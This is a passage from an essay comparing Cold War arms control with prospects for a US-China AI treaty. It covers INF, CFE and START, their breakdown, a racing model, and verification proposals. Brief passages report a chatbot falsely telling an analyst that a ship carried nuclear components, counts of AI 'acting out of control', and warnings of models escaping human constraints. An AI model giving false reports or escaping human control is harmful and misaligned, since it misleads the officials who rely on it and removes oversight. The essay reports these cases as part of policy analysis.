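The plausible American leaders differed less than the Soviet ones. Walter Mondale had promised to seek a nuclear freeze and disliked SDI. If he had beaten Reagan in 1984, Gorbachev would have had no reason to make the INF Treaty conditional on limits to missile defense, and the two governments might have finished START years earlier. But Mondale might have settled for limiting intermediate-range missiles rather than eliminating them, since the zero option was Reagan's proposal. He would also have had more trouble getting a treaty through the Senate, where conservatives found it hard to accuse Reagan of weakness.

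Bush would probably have moved more slowly than Reagan if he had been president in 1985. He did not share Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and nothing like Reykjavik would have happened under him. But he could hardly have refused the zero option if Gorbachev had accepted it.

Reagan signed no arms treaty with the three Soviet leaders he dealt with before Gorbachev, while Gorbachev signed treaties with both Reagan and George H. W. Bush. This pattern suggests that replacing Gorbachev would have mattered more than replacing Reagan, though there are too few cases to prove much, and the Soviet economy was deteriorating throughout.

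### How the treaties ended

All three treaties outlasted Gorbachev. The two sides had destroyed the last INF missiles by the middle of 1991, so a later Russian leader could not undo the treaty without building new ones. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Putin had already objected in 2007 that other countries were free to build the weapons Russia had given up. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian missile and China's freedom to build similar ones. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

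The CFE Treaty had broken down earlier. In 1999 its members agreed to replace the limits on the two alliances with limits on individual countries, but NATO governments would not ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

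START ran its full fifteen years, from December 1994 to December 2009. Russia stayed in it after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, although Moscow had reserved the right to leave START if that happened. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, by its own counting rules. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. Trump first called this a good idea, then said he preferred to negotiate a better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

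A similar gap had lasted from 1986, when the United States exceeded the SALT II limits, until 1994, when START took effect. But during most of those years the two governments were negotiating a treaty or preparing to carry one out, and relations were improving.

### Moscow's politics or Washington's choices?

Changes in Moscow explain much of this. Putin rejected the central idea of new thinking, that Russia was safer when its neighbors felt less threatened by it. His main complaint about the INF and CFE treaties was that they bound Russia unfairly, the same complaint Gorbachev's generals had made. These two treaties, which had demanded the most unequal cuts, broke down first, and strategic limits lasted longest. That is roughly what one would expect if the first two had depended more on Gorbachev's convictions.

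This comparison is only suggestive, because the situation had changed as much as the leaders had. The CFE Treaty set limits for the Warsaw Pact, which later dissolved, and most of its members joined NATO. Even a Russian president who admired Gorbachev would have wanted to revise the treaty. Authoritarian rule also did not make agreement impossible, since Putin extended New START for five years in 2021.

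American decisions mattered too. The United States left the ABM Treaty, which confirmed an old Soviet fear that it would not accept lasting limits on missile defense, and it expanded NATO over Russian objections. These choices gave Putin grievances, but they did not force him to build a banned missile or invade Ukraine. Russia appears to have broken the INF Treaty, and the United States then chose to end it rather than keep pressing for compliance.

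Washington bears more responsibility for the loss of the New START limits, because Putin had offered to keep them. But his offer was worth less than it would have been a few years earlier, because he had not restored inspections. The Americans would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, and satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

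## Do AI agreements need political change inside rival states?

The United States and China are competing to build AI systems that officials in both countries consider dangerous, and no treaty limits either country. People who want a treaty often cite the INF Treaty and START as precedents. Whether those precedents are encouraging depends on why Moscow and Washington signed them.

### Three hypotheses

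A shock may be enough to produce an AI agreement. If so, Washington and Beijing would probably do little until an AI system causes a disaster or nearly does. They would then probably agree on real limits fairly quickly, with the same leaders, companies and ministries in place.

Alternatively, leaders may have to change what they want, as Gorbachev did. An American president would have to stop treating AI as a race to win, and a Chinese leader would have to believe that China is less safe when Americans fear its AI. A leader who changed in this way would probably start offering things the other side had not demanded, such as access to data centers for inspectors. Without such a leader, a disaster might only persuade each government to spend more on getting ahead.

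Or control over decisions may have to pass to people outside the institutions that benefit from competition, much as Gorbachev kept his generals out of the Oka decision. In the United States, this would require a government body with its own experts and the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. In China, the leadership would need advice from people who do not answer to the army, the AI companies or the ministries that promote them. Until then, even a sincere leader would have to rely in negotiations on facts and drafts supplied by the institutions that benefit from competition.

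These hypotheses can be combined, since a shock could change a leader's mind and the leader could then change who makes the decisions. They differ on what is missing when a scare passes without a treaty.

### Would an AI disaster bring cooperation?

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, asserts that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." It acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But it treats climate change as a warning, because governments still find it hard to act even though scientists largely agree about the problem.

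*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the signatories already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. It defends the assumption by noting that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the two risks, and that governments willing to negotiate would probably agree with them. The assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but the paper does not explain how presidents come to share scientists' fears.

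Fear may not slow a race anyway, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its model, two countries race to deploy an AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*, and if it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- **Deploying first:** *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **Waiting while the rival deploys:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

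The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

If *I* is 1 and *π* is one-half, each country will want to go first once *V* passes 2. But if the harm from a disaster, *D*, is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 12, and if *D* is 100, only when *V* is above 102. A shock that only convinces leaders that a disaster would be worse than they thought doesn't delay deployment. If each country also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger *D* makes both hurry more. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war discourages an attack.

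A shock can help in this model if it makes leaders doubt their own systems. If *π* fell from one-half to one-tenth, neither country would want to go first until *V* reached 10. The model also assumes that waiting cannot prevent the disaster, because the rival will deploy regardless. That assumption would no longer hold under a treaty that both sides could verify. The model therefore gives good reason not to rely on one country's restraint, but little reason to reject an agreement.

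Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") recounts a CNN report of a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realized that the report was baseless.

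CNN published the story on 18 September. Chinese and American negotiators met two days later, and on the 26th their governments announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has linked the story to the channel, though the timing is suggestive. The idea also predates the story, since Xi Jinping already seemed serious about an AI "red phone" in 2023, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). If the near miss did influence the talks, it helped produce a way to communicate but no limits on AI.

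Smaller incidents have not led to limits on AI either. According to Huxiu, a British institute had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI acting out of control by August, including 306 in July.

### What advocates take from the Cold War

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that borrows heavily from INF and START. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. MIRI cites START's hundreds of on-site inspections and the rule in several Cold War treaties that neither side may interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. It expects large data centers to be fairly easy to check because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. The draft shows what a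 strict agreement might contain, but it can't give governments a reason to want one. Moscow offered intrusive inspections in 1987 because Gorbachev already wanted a treaty.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a rapid move to a new détente based on AI arms control. His precedents come from the late 1950s and early 1960s, not Gorbachev's time. He thinks calmer relations between the rival governments would also give American AI companies less reason to behave ruthlessly. If he is right, an agreement could come before any change in who makes decisions inside the rival states.

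Ferguson's own evidence makes this doubtful. In May 2026 the White House postponed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models. He cites reports that David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had opposed the order. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. A political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm had raised more than $125 million to oppose AI rules. People who can weaken a voluntary review would probably try to weaken a treaty too.

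Other researchers emphasize trust and shared ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux, who thinks a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint. It also cites Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology requires a high degree of trust because each side may expose its secrets. This work supports the view that leaders' beliefs have to change, though a shared vocabulary is not enough, since the START negotiators all spoke of "strategic stability" but used the term in rival ways.

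*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states with very different worldviews have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks China must become a democracy before it can join an AI agreement. But Haas found that American leaders came to trust Gorbachev mainly because of domestic change in the Soviet Union. If today's American leaders need similar reassurance about China, they may wait a long time.

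### What changed in the autumn of 2026?

Leaders' statements changed more than their governments' actions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that Chinese delegates at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. By September 2026 the two sides' positions had nearly reversed. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them.

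Trump's own statements shifted several times:

- **14 September:** He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- **24 September:** Before meeting Xi, he said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).
- **4 October:** He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported.
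- **Early November:** He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- **19 November:** He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

Trump had become more willing to admit that AI was risky, but he still judged safeguards by whether they would cause the United States to lose its lead.

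Chinese warnings were stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a warning about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse." In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

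The essay shows that party writers are now allowed to say such things, but it is weak evidence about policy. Soviet leaders and writers used reassuring language for years before Gorbachev changed arms policy.

The main change in policy was the September agreement between the United States and China to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI".

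They had also not publicly settled what counts as an incident. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people close to the talks, proposed starting with definitions of serious risk and deadlines for reporting. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

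Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails. That claim is doubtful, because the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions only Xi's call for more coordination and for keeping AI under human control. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Five days later, Gilad Abiri was still arguing in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system.

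China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. A law, unlike an essay, would bind developers, but the announcement was only a promise.

There is less evidence of change in who makes the decisions. Trump put an intelligence official in charge of a task force and gave Bessent a leading role in the talks, but the June order left the review of new models voluntary. In Beijing, the agency that announced the legislation is also responsible for economic growth. The largest change may be in Congress, which Democrats won in November's midterm elections. Congress helped keep SDI tests within limits in 1987. Ferguson cites polls in which 76 percent of Americans want AI regulated.

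### Where the analogy fails

Gorbachev wanted relief from a competition that his country was losing, and Xi has much less reason to want it. AsiaOne quotes a Taiwanese scholar who thinks Xi's goal in meeting Trump was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking." Huxiu cites a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means users would choose the American model only about 55 percent of the time. That gap is far smaller than the one between the Soviet and American economies, though such a ranking is a poor measure of dangerous abilities.

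A close race might still make a treaty easier, since equal limits would not put either country at a large disadvantage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes the related point that governments' incentives may depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In such a race, the unequal Soviet cuts are a poor guide to the terms of an AI treaty, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up more than the other.

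AI is also worth much more to its owners than missiles were. An SS-20 earned no money, and scrapping it did not slow Soviet growth. Limits on AI could deprive companies and governments of substantial income and prevent medical and scientific advances. Private companies build the leading systems in both countries, and an American president cannot ordinarily dismiss a chief executive the way Gorbachev could replace a defense minister in a weekend. Washington can still regulate companies and restrict chip exports, so limiting AI depends on political will as much as on legal power.

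The INF Treaty banned objects that inspectors could find and count, though some were hard to identify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25, a long-range missile, so inspectors had to tell them apart by their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous, and a model can be copied.

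MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by monitoring chips instead of abilities. But better software can get more out of the same chips, so capability could grow even if the number of chips stayed constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a government might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. That is sensible if leaders believe a secret project could give them a decisive advantage.

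### Do modest and deep agreements need different conditions?

The agreements of 1963 are a good counterexample to the claim that rivals must liberalize before they can reach agreements. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington set up a hotline, and then joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Khrushchev had relaxed Stalin's system years earlier, but Soviet politics did not open up between the crisis and the treaty, and the leaders who had caused the crisis were the same ones who made the agreements.

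However, the test ban still allowed underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both sides also continued their weapons programs.

| Agreement | What each side gave up | Foreign inspectors | New Soviet leadership first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | No | No |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Most kinds of nuclear test | No | No |
| SALT I and ABM treaties, 1972 | Some future weapons | No | No |
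| INF Treaty, 1987 | A whole class of missiles | Yes | Yes |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Many existing weapons, mostly Soviet | Yes | Yes |
| START, 1991 | About two-fifths of counted warheads | Yes | Yes |

The deeper agreements, which required states to destroy weapons and admit inspectors, all came after Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims and who made decisions. This suggests that political change mattered, but three treaties signed by one leader are close to a single case. Russia signed New START, which also had inspections, in 2010 without liberalizing, though the negotiators could build on START. The United States did not need comparable political change in 1987, since Reagan had already proposed the main terms.

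A shock followed by ordinary bargaining could therefore plausibly produce more agreements like those of 1963. The incident channel is one such agreement. Another is the November 2024 understanding that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites as an example of rivals cooperating. Neither requires a government to slow its AI program.

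A cap on the size of future data centers would resemble the treaties of 1972. Satellites could check the largest buildings, and neither side would have to destroy anything, so the cap might not need a leader like Gorbachev. It would still have to overcome opposition from companies that want to build larger data centers, and would need revision as chips and software improved. MIRI's proposal is closer to the INF Treaty, because governments would have to move existing chips and admit foreign monitors to sites with military and commercial secrets. Fear alone did not persuade Soviet leaders to accept that kind of access in 1963 or 1983.
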